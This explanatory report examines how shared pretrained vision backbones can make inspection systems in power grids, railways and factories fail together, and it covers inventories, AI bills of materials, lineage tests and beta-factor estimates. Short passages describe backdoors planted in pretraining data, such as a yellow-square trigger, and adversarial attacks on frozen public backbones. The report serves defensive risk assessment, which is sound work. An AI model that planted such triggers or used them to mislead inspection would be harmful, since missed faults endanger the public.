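# Correlated failure from shared pretrained vision models in energy, transport and manufacturing

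## Shared vision models and why their failures can coincide

Power companies, railways and factories use image recognition to find cracked insulators, damaged rails and flawed parts. Many of these systems start from a pretrained model, a neural network that someone else has trained on a large general collection of images and published for others to adapt. Reuse saves money and labour, but it also puts the same component, and any flaws it has, into systems whose owners may not know of each other. Correlated failure means that such systems fail together more often than unrelated systems would.

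Few grid or railway operators publish which vision models they run, so outsiders can say little about how many use the same one. Model use in manufacturing is better documented. Researchers have measured how flaws pass from a pretrained model into the systems that reuse it, but mostly on standard research datasets, so any claim about a real grid or railway rests partly on inference.

### How an inspection system comes to contain someone else's model

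A vision model of this kind has two parts. Most of its layers form the backbone (or encoder), which turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The remaining few layers form the head, which turns the features into an answer such as "cracked" or "sound". For an image x, the model computes h(x) = f(g(x)), where g is the backbone and f is the head. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025), a paper on attacks against such models, uses roughly this notation. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside both parts, until the model answers correctly on example images. Pretraining does this for the backbone, using images that may have nothing to do with insulators or rails.

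For years, vision models were pretrained mostly on ImageNet, a collection of over a million hand-labelled photographs. ResNet, a network design from 2016, dates from that period and is still in use. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors at the tyre maker Michelin, treats a 50-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet as still the standard approach in industrial vision.

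CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from captions instead of hand-made labels. Its training moves the features of a picture closer to those of its own caption and further from those of other captions. DINO, a method from Meta, uses no labels or text. A "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network on different crops of the same picture, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's (Scardecchia, 2025, *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*). YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a family of object detectors, backbone and head together, that draw boxes around objects and name them in a single pass. An operator can download a YOLO detector trained on everyday photographs and retrain it to mark broken fittings.

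These names refer to different kinds of things, which matters when counting shared models. ResNet is a design, so two companies that each train one from random weights share little else. If they download the same file of pretrained ResNet weights, they also share everything that pretraining put into it, including mistakes.

The pretraining method also affects which features a model learns. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO backbones with the same architecture on the same 10 million images, and the two reached similar accuracy on ImageNet (65.8 and 66.4 per cent). But the CLIP backbone grouped images by object type and by any text in the picture, while the DINO backbone responded more to colour and style. So a change of lighting or a painted warning sign may well disturb the two kinds of backbone to different degrees, though the study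 did not test that.

Few operators could do the pretraining themselves. Liu and colleagues put the original CLIP at 73,000 hours, or more than eight years, on a single V100, a graphics processor common at the time. The original DINO needed about 1,000 hours, on far fewer images. In practice, the shortage of labelled faults is a tighter constraint. Somebody who knows the product has to outline each defect by hand, and a well-run plant produces few defects. One of the datasets that Gharbage and colleagues used, of defective rubber rings, has 158 training images. A large network that starts from random weights tends to memorise such a small set, while a pretrained one has much less left to learn.

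Meta's latest version, presented in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), is also meant to let one unchanged backbone serve many tasks at once, which saves computing on small devices such as a drone's onboard processor. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights, then distilled it by training smaller models to reproduce its output. Two operators who choose different sizes from this family are therefore still using closely related models.

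Publishers post the weights on public repositories such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them in minutes. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, noted 24 million downloads of the language model BERT in a single month of 2022. Automated systems download the same file repeatedly, so this isn't a count of users, but it suggests how much use can concentrate on one model.

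In a hypothetical example, a grid company uses drones to photograph the insulators on its power lines, a railway photographs its track from an inspection train, and a factory photographs metal parts on a conveyor belt. The three companies have no dealings with one another, but their engineers all downloaded the same backbone from the same repository, and each team trained its own head on its own pictures.

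### Frozen backbones and full fine-tuning

How much the three companies' models still have in common depends on what each company did with the backbone. A company can freeze the backbone, keeping its weights exactly as published, and train only the head. Or it can use full fine-tuning, which continues training every weight in the model on the company's own images. *Secure Transfer Learning* describes the usual practice as training mainly the head while freezing the backbone or adjusting it slightly.

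Freezing takes less compute, and whether it lowers accuracy depends on the images. Gharbage and colleagues compared the two regimes on the ConvNeXt backbone design, once with ImageNet pretraining and once with weights distilled from DINOv3. The scores below are out of 100 and are comparable only within a row, because the measure differs between tasks.

| Images | ImageNet, frozen | ImageNet, fully fine-tuned | DINOv3, frozen | DINOv3, fully fine-tuned |
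|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel surfaces | 62.04 | 62.97 | 62.40 | 64.01 |
| Rubber rings | 73.25 | 73.26 | 72.32 | 75.60 |
| Aerial photographs | 72.89 | 82.88 | 70.36 | 84.50 |
| X-rays of castings | 21.32 | 29.74 | 7.88 | 27.84 |

Each configuration was run with only one random seed, so a gap of one point may be chance, but the gaps on aerial photographs and X-rays are probably too large for that. Freezing the backbone lowers scores only slightly on steel and rubber, but by ten points or more on aerial photographs. It seems to matter less on satellite images. For the largest version of *CGEarthEye* (2025), a backbone pretrained on such images, freezing reduced accuracy by a little over 2 per cent on the hardest dataset and by under 0.8 per cent on the others. Given these results, the factory and the railway in the example could reasonably freeze the backbone, and the grid company, which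 uses drone photographs, could reasonably fine-tune all of it.

Fine-tuning may not have removed the original model's flaws from the grid company's version. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain et al., 2022) gives a simple mathematical reason, using a linear classifier with weights w. Each training step on an image x with label y changes w along the gradient (σ(w·x) − y)x, where σ squashes the score w·x into a number between 0 and 1. The change is always a multiple of x. If the company has fewer training images than each image has dimensions, some directions lie outside the span of those images, and w keeps its pretrained value in those directions however long training runs. Fine-tuning therefore cannot correct the classifier's reaction to a pattern that never appears in the company's images. Deep networks are not linear, so this argument gives a reason to suspect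 the same problem in them but does not prove it.

Their experiments support this fairly well. ImageNet has classes for tennis balls and chain-link fences, and models pretrained on it react strongly to round yellow shapes and wire mesh. Salman and colleagues adapted such a model to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles that has neither class, then overlaid the shapes on the test images. The adapted models reacted to them whether or not the backbone was frozen, while models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 did not. This sensitivity is relevant to railways, which have a lot of wire fencing beside their tracks.

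Full fine-tuning does help in some cases. In another test, the same researchers planted a yellow square in some of the dog pictures in ImageNet before pretraining. The square later misled the adapted models under both full fine-tuning and training of the head alone, though less under full fine-tuning. The researchers also tried adding yellow squares at random to the new training images so that the square no longer predicted anything, which required knowing that the square was the problem. Full fine-tuning then removed the effect, but training the head alone did not.

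Two more recent results further weaken the case that full fine-tuning removes flaws inherited from pretraining. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines a chest X-ray model with a component that attends to annotations in the corners of images. The component did so on 123 test images before adaptation and on 121 of them after full fine-tuning. The new X-rays also had corner annotations, so nothing in the training data discouraged this. *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models* (2026) examines the detection of fake eyes held up to iris scanners. When the images changed from near-infrared to visible light, full fine-tuning cut DINOv3's error rate from 42 to 21 per cent but raised that of its predecessor, DINOv2, to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

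An operator who freezes the backbone therefore inherits all its flaws, while one who fine-tunes it inherits an unknown part of them that only testing can measure.

### What makes failures coincide

Several systems that inherit the same flaw can all fail because of it. Engineers call this common-mode failure, though they do not agree on the term's meaning. In Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, the entry *common mode failure* (2014) covers systems that fail in the same manner because of a single event or cause. A newer entry, *common mode failures* (2024), requires only that the systems fail in the same manner and allows different causes, while *common cause failures* (2015) requires only a single cause. The 2014 definition is the useful one for shared vision models, because it describes several systems failing in the same way from one shared cause,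 in this case a fault in the features that the backbone supplies to all of them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) prefers the term "common cause", but its account of how such failures happen in the instruments and controls of nuclear plants, *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009), also applies to shared vision models. Several components must have the same fault, and an event must trigger it. The IAEA counts the resulting failures as concurrent if there is too little time between them for repair or recovery. That window is shorter for a reactor than for an inspection programme. If the grid company's model misses a cracked insulator in March, the insulator stays cracked until the next inspection, perhaps a year later, and a track defect that the railway misses in June falls within the same window.

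Redundant channels in a reactor run identical software and monitor the same plant, so one unusual condition can trigger a failure in all of them at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) warns of this kind of common-cause failure, which can either prevent a safety function from acting when it should or make it act when it should not. For an inspection model, those would be a missed fault and a false alarm.

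The three companies in the example have no such common input, since the drone's photograph of an insulator never reaches the factory. A flaw that all three inherited could cause an error at the grid company one winter and another at the factory two summers later, and each company would treat its error as an ordinary mistake. They would fail together only if something triggered the flaw in all three at once.

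Most research on shared algorithms studies a different arrangement, so its results should be applied here with care. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on one algorithm, and prove that this can lower the overall quality of decisions even when nothing unusual happens. Their decision-makers are firms whose choices interact, for instance because they compete for the same job applicants, whereas a grid company and a railway do not compete for the insulators they inspect.

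Bommasani and colleagues tested more directly whether sharing a vision model makes systems fail together. They built pairs of systems to judge celebrity photographs, one for earrings and one for necklaces, and measured how much more often both erred on the same photograph than they would if their errors were independent. By this measure, errors coincided more in pairs built on a frozen CLIP backbone than in pairs built on a fully fine-tuned one. But they coincided most in pairs trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suspect that the systems trained from scratch all picked up the quirks of the one celebrity dataset, and that CLIP's much broader pretraining guarded against this. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites the study to support the idea that adopting the same foundation model worsens joint failure. The study's experiments on shared training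 data do support a link between sharing and joint failure, but its results on vision models are mixed.

The three companies train on separate pictures, so they lack the shared dataset that seems to have caused the problem there. The main thing they have in common is the backbone. Three things might trigger a flaw in it everywhere at once, but they differ considerably in how closely they would synchronise the failures.

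The most ordinary way for failures to coincide is a shared change in conditions. Snow, smoke or low winter sun can make the images from both the grid company and the railway unlike anything in their training data during the same week. The factory's cameras are indoors and would be unaffected. The factory could be affected too if all three companies bought the same new camera, or if a supplier changed how its cameras compress images. The iris experiment and the X-ray scores above show how badly a backbone can perform on a new kind of image, but not that companies in different industries encounter new kinds of image at the same time, and in most cases they probably do not.

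A shared software or model update synchronises failures much more closely, since the fault itself arrives everywhere within days. If a faulty new version spoils the features of everyday pictures, each company's normal work is enough to trigger the failure. New weights don't affect a company that keeps its own copy of the old ones until it chooses to upgrade, and they reach the grid company's fine-tuned system only when the company repeats the training. However, an update to the shared code that resizes and colour-corrects pictures before they enter the model could disrupt both frozen and fine-tuned systems.

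A deliberate attack is the only one of the three whose timing someone chooses. The attacker might alter an image or an object so that the model misreads it (an adversarial example), or might have hidden a backdoor in the backbone before publication, so that a chosen pattern triggers a wrong answer. If the backbone is frozen and anyone can download it, the attacker can practise on an exact copy. But the attacker still has to place the pattern on a pylon, beside a track and inside a factory, or break into three separate image feeds.

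## Finding out which systems share a model

The three companies in the example cannot know that they all downloaded the same backbone, but each can find out what its own systems contain. This is worth doing before companies compare lists, because the same backbone may be in several systems that one company bought from different suppliers.

### Making the inventory

The inventory should start from decisions rather than software. It should list every system that uses images to guide what a person or machine does, including those built into cameras or robots. A single factory may have several. *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems* (Amos, 2025) mentions models that spot cracks in castings, align robotic arms and reject mislabelled vials. The inventory should also record who or what acts on each system's output and how soon, since a person who reviews photographs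 a week later can catch errors that a robot arm cannot.

If the company's own engineers trained the model, their training code shows which weights they started from. A name such as "ResNet-50" isn't precise enough, because Torchvision, a widely used library of vision models, offers two files of ImageNet weights for that network, from different training runs. The company should therefore record the exact file, the version of the repository it came from, a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents) and whether the engineers froze the backbone or fine-tuned it. It should also keep a copy of the original file, because some later checks need it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), a paper on language models, cites a backdoor detector that works less well without the base model's weights.

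If a supplier built the system, the company has to ask:

- Which file of pretrained weights did you start from, and where did you get it?
- Did you freeze the backbone, fine-tune it, or train from random weights?
- Did you train the model to reproduce another model's output, and if so, which model's?
- Which datasets did you use, and do your other customers' systems use them too?
- Which libraries load, resize and colour-correct the images, and in which versions?
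- Will you tell us before you change any of this?

The last question is needed because the answers go out of date. A supplier can switch to a different backbone in a routine update without the customer noticing, and *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* lists this among the reasons to verify a model's origin again during operation.

Each entry also needs a date and a note of what supports it: the company's own training record, a supplier's statement, or a test. An entry with no support should read "unknown" rather than be left blank, because readers may take a blank to mean "not shared" and underestimate the risk.

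### What two systems can have in common

Two systems can share weights, an architecture, pretraining data or a software library, and each kind of sharing can carry different failures.

| Shared item | Example | Failures that can reach both systems |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Both started from the same ResNet-50 file | Blind spots and false associations in the features; any hidden backdoor |
| Architecture | Both use ResNet-50, but from separately trained files | Limits of the design, such as an input resolution too low for hairline cracks |
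| Pretraining data | Two different designs, both pretrained on ImageNet | Wrong labels, gaps and planted pictures in the dataset |
| Software library | Unrelated models behind the same image-loading code | Errors in resizing or colour; security holes |

Systems that use the same weights usually also share an architecture and training history. But two models can have the same architecture and training data and still have different weights. For example, the CLIP and DINO backbones that Liu and colleagues compared shared an architecture and training images but learned different features.

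Models with different weights can still make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same data. ImageNet's pictures of tennis balls and chain-link fences could leave the same false associations in any model pretrained on it, whatever its design. But shared data is often impossible to trace. LAION, a non-profit organisation, publishes models that reproduce OpenAI's CLIP but have different weights. Both LAION and OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web, but OpenAI never published its training set, so outsiders can't measure the overlap.

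Systems with unrelated models can still share a software library, and an inventory that lists only models will miss this. A library update that swaps the red and blue channels of every image would affect every system that installs it, including systems whose owners chose different backbones to avoid failing together.

Distilled models are hard to classify in the table. A distilled model has its own weights and sometimes a different architecture, but it may well have learned its teacher's mistakes, so the inventory should list the teacher as an ancestor.

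### Evidence of use in the three industries

How much an outsider can find out varies across the three industries. In energy and transport, most published work that names a backbone is academic, and accounts of working systems seldom mention one. The consequences in the table below are inferred from each system's purpose, not from accident records.

| Use | Public evidence about the model | If the system misses something | If it raises a false alarm |
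|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines | Backbones named mainly in academic prototypes | A cracked insulator stays in place until the next inspection | A crew makes a wasted trip |
| Substations | Same | An overheating connector goes on heating | Staff investigate sound equipment |
| Solar farms | Same | A faulty panel goes on losing output | A technician makes a wasted visit |
| Track inspection | Same | Trains go on running over the defect | The railway slows trains for no reason |
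| Traffic monitoring | Same, though a published detector can do the job unchanged | The control room learns of a crash late | Staff respond to nothing |
| Driver assistance | Systems in operation; makers rarely disclose the network | The car doesn't brake | The car brakes for nothing |
| Factory inspection | Systems in operation, according to the trade press; backbones named in research | A faulty part reaches a customer | The factory scraps a good part or stops the line |

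To inspect power lines and track, researchers commonly retrain a YOLO detector on pictures of insulators or rail fastenings. These prototypes show that a shared model can be used for inspection, but not that any utility or railway put one into service, or that a system in service kept the prototype's backbone.

Traffic monitoring systems probably share the most, although this is inferred from how convenient sharing is, not from city records. Published YOLO detectors already recognise cars, buses, lorries and bicycles, so a city can use one to count vehicles without further training. Its system then has the same head and backbone as every other system that runs that detector unchanged.

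In driver assistance, the main clue to a shared model is a shared supplier. Carmakers and their camera suppliers tend to train their own networks and keep them secret, so their systems may not use a public backbone. But if one supplier sells the same camera unit to several carmakers, their cars share everything inside it, including the network.

The best evidence comes from manufacturing, but it is indirect. Amos writes that production lines now rely on vision models, and that a wrong output can cause a good part to be rejected, a robot to drop a product, or a safety gate to shut and halt the whole line. His article is a trade commentary, and he doesn't name a plant or a backbone in it. Gharbage and colleagues name the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet as a standard backbone, but they ran their experiments on datasets, not a running production line, so their claim is informed opinion about what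 factories use.

PatchCore, a research method for finding defects, shows how factories could end up with identical backbones. It needs no pictures of faults. The software passes pictures of good products through a frozen backbone, usually one pretrained on ImageNet, and stores the features of each small patch in a memory bank M. For a new picture x, it computes the features g_p(x) of every patch p and measures how far each lies from its nearest neighbour in the bank. In simplified form, the picture's score is the largest of these distances:

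s(x) = max over p of ( min over m in M of ‖g_p(x) − m‖ )

A high score means that at least one patch does not resemble any part of a good product. The method does not change the backbone, so two factories that use it with the same starting file have exactly the same weights, even if one makes tyres and the other makes bottles. If the backbone gives a certain kind of scratch nearly the same features as a clean surface, the score stays low and both factories miss the scratch. Adding more pictures of good products to the bank would not help either factory.

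### What download counts can and cannot tell

Operators publish so little that it is tempting to use download counts from public repositories instead. Downloads are concentrated in a small share of models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's logs from June 2020 to August 2025 and took the 200 most downloaded models of each week. Many models appeared in more than one week, so the 265 weekly lists contained only 2,875 different models, out of about 1.9 million on the site. Those 2,875 accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) attributes the same percentage to just 200 models, which looks like a misreading of the sampling method.

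Vision models are among the most downloaded models. In Longpre and colleagues' all-time list, which counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time, three of the top four entries are a set of YOLO detectors called adetailer (2.9 per cent of downloads), a copy of another YOLO model (2.4 per cent) and a large CLIP model (2.1 per cent). Downloads are also concentrated among a small number of publishers. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, a community article on the site by Loïck Bourdois (2025), reports that 50 publishers held 80 per cent of downloads in October 2025 and that computer vision made up 21 per cent of those publishers' downloads, with CLIP as the most downloaded vision model.

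More recent counts are similar. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, examined the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026 and found that the top 100 accounted for 53.4 per cent of that group's downloads. Most models attract almost no interest. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2.67 million public models in February 2026. About 967,000 were at least six months old and large enough to contain real weights, and only 66,909 of those had two or more likes.

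None of these download figures measures deployment. Much of the traffic comes from software that downloads a model again each time it runs a test. The 2025 count of publishers' downloads put the site's total at 45.4 billion. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and left out rarely downloaded models. Their total for nearly the same period was 2.2 billion, about a twentieth as many.

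Even an accurate count of a model's users would not show what they use it for. The adetailer detectors are named after an add-on for image generators that finds faces and hands so that the software can redraw them. The seventh most downloaded model on the whole site in October 2025 detects explicit pictures. User counts for these models would tell us little about railways.

Download counts are just as likely to understate a model's use as to overstate it. A company can download a file from Hugging Face once and copy it to a thousand cameras, or it can get the file elsewhere. Bourdois notes that there are several alternatives to Hugging Face's software library for vision, and that it is unclear whether vision engineers use that library. Object detectors made up only 0.9 per cent of the top publishers' downloads, which may partly reflect the use of these alternatives rather than a lack of interest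 in object detection.

Counts of derivatives, the models that others have built from a given one, seem closer to what an assessor wants. But the largest recent counts are for Qwen, Alibaba's family of mainly language models, and they vary with the definition of a derivative. Hugging Face's March 2026 report counted over 113,000 for Qwen, or over 200,000 if it included every model tagged "Qwen". Its August report, which Constellation Research quotes, gives 151,448 derivatives on the site for Qwen and 82,506 for Google. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen (Fortune, 2026).

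For vision backbones, such counts would be even less complete. The site's family trees depend on a tag in which each publisher names the parent model (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*), and this tag is often missing for older models. A grid company that fine-tunes a backbone for its own use also has no reason to upload the result. The counts are still useful for deciding where to look first. An assessor with an unidentified model should compare it with CLIP, ResNet, DINO and YOLO before trying lesser-known models.

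### AI bills of materials

Suppliers can answer most of the questions above in a standard form. Manufacturers have long kept a bill of materials, a list of the parts in a product, and *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how the software industry adopted the idea. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, are two widely used machine-readable formats for software lists. An ordinary software list has no fields for training data or for the model from which another was derived, so both formats have added fields for AI.

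The ancestry field is the most useful one for tracing shared models. SPDX can link two items with the relationship "descendantOf", and CycloneDX can list a component's ancestors under "pedigree". If the railway in the example filled in this field, its track model's entry would lead to the exact ResNet or DINO file it started from, and software could search thousands of such lists for the same ancestor.

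*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compares SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 with a longer list of security-relevant fields. Both formats have fields for the model's name, identifier, version and licence. Only CycloneDX has an equivalent field for a list of hashes covering every file. Neither has one for signatures or quantisation, the rounding of weights to fewer digits so that a model fits on a small device. The missing quantisation field matters for trackside cameras because a quantised copy has a different hash from its original, so a search for matching hashes won't connect them.

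A larger problem is that suppliers often have little to put in the fields. Many build on models whose own publishers documented almost nothing:

- A third of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no model card, the page on which a publisher describes a model.
- More than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face name no parent, according to a measurement that *modelDNA* (2026) cites.
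- Only 14 per cent of 159,000 models disclosed their training datasets, in a study that *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarises.

Popular models are better documented than others, but disclosure of their training data is declining. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent by 2025.

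Automatic tools cannot recover information that nobody recorded. *AIGen* (2026) presents a tool that produces SPDX lists partly from training records and partly from text written by a language model. An operator should ask which fields the language model wrote, because those may be plausible guesses rather than evidence. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examines CycloneDX lists generated from models' existing documentation, and such a list can hardly include a parent model that the documentation omits.

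A supplier that refuses to disclose anything can still deliver a correctly formatted list with one component called "proprietary vision model". The operator cannot tell from this which pretrained model the system uses. Its right to a fuller answer depends on its contract and, in some places, on legal documentation requirements.

Even an honest supplier may leave distillation out of a bill of materials. The student's weights did not come from the teacher's file, so the supplier may not think of the teacher as a source model. The list above therefore includes a separate question about distillation.

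### Tests that infer lineage

When the documents are missing, an operator may be able to work out a model's origin by examining the model itself. How much the operator can learn depends on whether it can read the weights file.

A frozen backbone is easy to recognise if a system's weight file is available, because its weights are identical to those in the published file. Full fine-tuning changes the weights, but usually by amounts that are small compared with the original weights. Two networks that started from different random weights are not close in this way, even if they have the same architecture and do the same job equally well.

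Pruning (deleting weights that contribute little) and quantisation make this comparison less reliable, so researchers have developed more robust ones. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a method for residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. Training gives all such networks a common pattern, whether or not they are related, so the method subtracts that pattern and compares what remains. In tests on small residual networks and the language model GPT-2, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair, even when one model in the related pair had been pruned or quantised.

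Methods for tracing model lineage have had fewer convincing tests on vision models. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) reports reliable results for a method that covers classifiers as well as language models. But *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) objects that an earlier method, Neural Lineage, was evaluated on small networks that were very different from one another. Real models mostly come from a handful of starting points and training recipes with minor variations, which makes it harder to tell which model descends from which.

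*Witness Overlap* (2026) separates the question of whether two models belong to the same family from the question of which one came first. For common-mode failure, the first question usually matters more, so an operator seldom needs the full lineage. If the railway's model and the factory's model both descend from one backbone, they can share its flaws whether or not one was derived from the other.

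An operator should also set the threshold to allow more false matches than the designers of these tests would, and then look into them. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst error, which makes sense when the result may be a public claim that somebody copied a model. In a risk inventory, an engineer can check a false match in a few hours, but a missed match leaves a shared weakness out of every later calculation.

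If the model is sealed inside a camera, only its outputs are available. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a test for that situation. The tester sends the same inputs to the unknown model, to its suspected parent and to several control models that are not its parent. Any two models will agree sometimes, so the controls provide a baseline. Suppose the unknown model agrees with the suspected parent on 610 of 1,000 inputs, and with the closest of five controls on 540. The gap is 7 percentage points, with a standard error of roughly 2.2. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, even with five comparisons. (The calculation is rough, since it ignores the fact that all the answers come from the same inputs.)

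This test for language models would need adapting for inspection cameras, because an inspection model outputs "cracked" or "sound", while a published backbone gives no such output until somebody trains a head for it. The tester would have to train heads on the suspected backbone and on each control, using the same labelled pictures. Overall agreement would be nearly useless as a measure, because two models that are each right 95 per cent of the time agree on about 90.5 per cent of pictures even if their errors are unrelated (0.95² + 0.05²). The tester would need to compare only the errors, preferably on unusual pictures that cause many of them. This approach seems reasonable, but it is extrapolated from the published method and has no results of its own.

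Distillation is even harder for weight-based tests to detect. Thakur and Khoury's score groups distilled models with unrelated ones, which they count as a success because they want to detect copied weights, not similar behaviour. An operator wants to know about both. The smaller DINOv3 models are distilled from the largest one, so a weight-based test could well classify two of them as unrelated despite their shared teacher. An output test might detect the resemblance, but models trained on similar images can also produce similar outputs. If a supplier doesn't disclose which model a sealed camera uses, a distilled model inside it may remain unidentified.

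### An inventory for the three companies

Suppose the three companies share a ResNet-50 backbone pretrained on ImageNet, and call the file A. Suppose each company has also bought one other vision system. All the entries are invented.

| System | What acts on the output | Starting weights | Backbone | Image library | Basis for the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: insulators, by drone | Maintenance planner, within weeks | File A | Fully fine-tuned | P, version 2.1 | Own training record |
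| Grid: substation camera | Control room, within minutes | Small DINOv3 model | Frozen | Q, version 4.0 | Supplier's bill of materials |
| Railway: track, by train | Track engineer, within days | File A | Frozen | P, version 2.1 | Weights match exactly |
| Railway: level-crossing camera | Signaller, within seconds | Medium DINOv3 model | Fully fine-tuned | Unknown | Supplier's letter |
| Factory: metal parts | Sorting gate, at once | File A | Frozen | P, version 1.8 | Weights match exactly |
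| Factory: robot alignment | Robot arm, at once | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Supplier declined to answer |

The track, metal-parts and insulator systems were all built from File A. The track and metal-parts systems have identical backbones, so any flaw in the backbone's features is present in both. The insulator system was fine-tuned and has kept an unknown part of those flaws.

The link between the substation camera and the crossing camera is easier to overlook. Their DINOv3 models have different sizes and hashes, and comparing the weights might not reveal the connection. It is known here only because both suppliers said which weights they started from and Meta has published how it made the DINOv3 family.

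The library column groups the systems differently. If version 2.0 of library P introduced an error in how it resizes pictures, the insulator and track systems both have that error. The metal-parts system does not, because it still uses version 1.8, even though all three systems started from file A.

The remaining system is the robot's camera, whose model could descend from file A, from DINOv3 or from neither, and could be unrelated to every other model in the table. The robot acts on the camera's output before anyone can check it. Until the supplier answers, the factory should assume this camera may share a backbone with the one that inspects its metal parts, because a single flaw could then affect both the assembly of a part and the inspection meant to catch the mistake.

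## Estimating how far failures will coincide

The inventory shows that the railway's track system and the factory's metal-parts system have the same backbone, but not how often the two will fail together. Reliability engineers have simple formulas that turn an assumption about shared causes into a probability of joint failure. For vision models, little evidence supports any particular assumption, so an assessor will usually end up with a range of probabilities.

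### Joint failure of two systems

A failure probability always refers to some unit, such as one picture, one week or one inspection round. Take a week, and suppose that each of two systems fails in it with probability p. Let A equal 1 if the track system fails that week and 0 if it doesn't, and define B in the same way for the metal-parts system. The error correlation ρ is the ordinary statistical correlation between A and B:

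ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Here p² is the probability that both would fail if they were independent, and p(1 − p) is the variance of A and of B. Independent systems have a ρ of 0, and systems that always fail together have a ρ of 1. Solving for the joint probability gives:

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.01, two independent systems both fail with probability 0.0001, or about once in 190 years. At ρ = 0.3, the probability is 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099, or about 0.0031, which is about once in six years. Joint failure is about 31 times as likely, even though each system is as reliable as before.

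When failures are rare, p² is tiny and the joint probability is close to ρp. This limits what an operator can gain by improving each system separately. Halving p cuts the joint probability to a quarter if the systems fail independently, but only to about half if ρ is 0.3.

ρ is easier to understand as the probability that one system copies the other's result. Suppose the metal-parts system copies the track system's result with probability c, and otherwise fails or works independently. Both then fail with probability p(c + (1 − c)p), which equals p² + cp(1 − p), so c equals ρ. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for error consistency, a standard measure of whether two classifiers make mistakes on the same pictures. If the classifiers are equally accurate, error consistency equals ρ.

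If the failure probabilities differ, the probability that both systems fail becomes p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), and ρ cannot reach 1. For systems that fail 1 and 5 per cent of the time, the highest possible ρ is about 0.44, and at that value the better system fails only when the worse one does. So a ρ of 0.4 could mean moderate dependence between two equally accurate systems or almost total dependence between two whose failure rates differ this much.

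### The beta factor

Engineers who assess safety equipment usually start from causes instead of correlations. Their beta-factor model splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a part, βλ, due to a cause shared with the other components in its group. In the simplest version, the shared cause disables the whole group at once. The probability that two systems both fail is then about βp + ((1 − β)p)². With β = 0.3 and p = 0.01 this is 0.00305, almost the same as the formula above gives for ρ = 0.3. For a pair of systems that seldom fail, an assessor can treat β and ρ as the same number.

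Estimates of β made without failure records have tended to be too low, at least in the oil and gas industry. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and separated independent failures of valves, detectors and transmitters from those with a shared cause. They found β values of 11 to 20 per cent, depending on the equipment. The industry's data handbook had given 5 to 7 per cent, and such values generally came from expert judgement and the nuclear industry. For certain types of equipment, some installations had no common-cause failures, while others had far more than the average.

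None of this establishes the right β for a shared backbone, but it suggests that an expert's guess of "a few per cent" deserves some suspicion until somebody has checked it against failures.

Where engineers lack records, they estimate β with a checklist, such as the one in IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems. They score the equipment on its design, environment and maintenance, and convert the total into a β. A company could build a similar checklist from its inventory, with points for a shared weights file, a shared image library or a common update schedule. The scores would be guesswork at first, because the existing checklists presumably reflect experience with hardware. They could still help to rank pairs of systems, but the resulting β would only be a rough estimate.

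### Sharing leaves the average alone and changes the extremes

If 100 operators each run one system that has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given week, the expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1 per week. Dependence between the failures doesn't change this average, because expected values add whether or not the events are related, but it does change how the failures are spread over the weeks.

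| How failures arise | Weeks with no failure | Weeks with ten or more | Weeks when all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 37% | Fewer than one in ten million | Practically none |
| 30% of failures from one cause that hits everyone | 49% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Only in bad weeks, when each system has a 31% chance of failing | 97% | 3.3% | Practically none |
| All from one cause that hits everyone | 99% | 1% | 1% |

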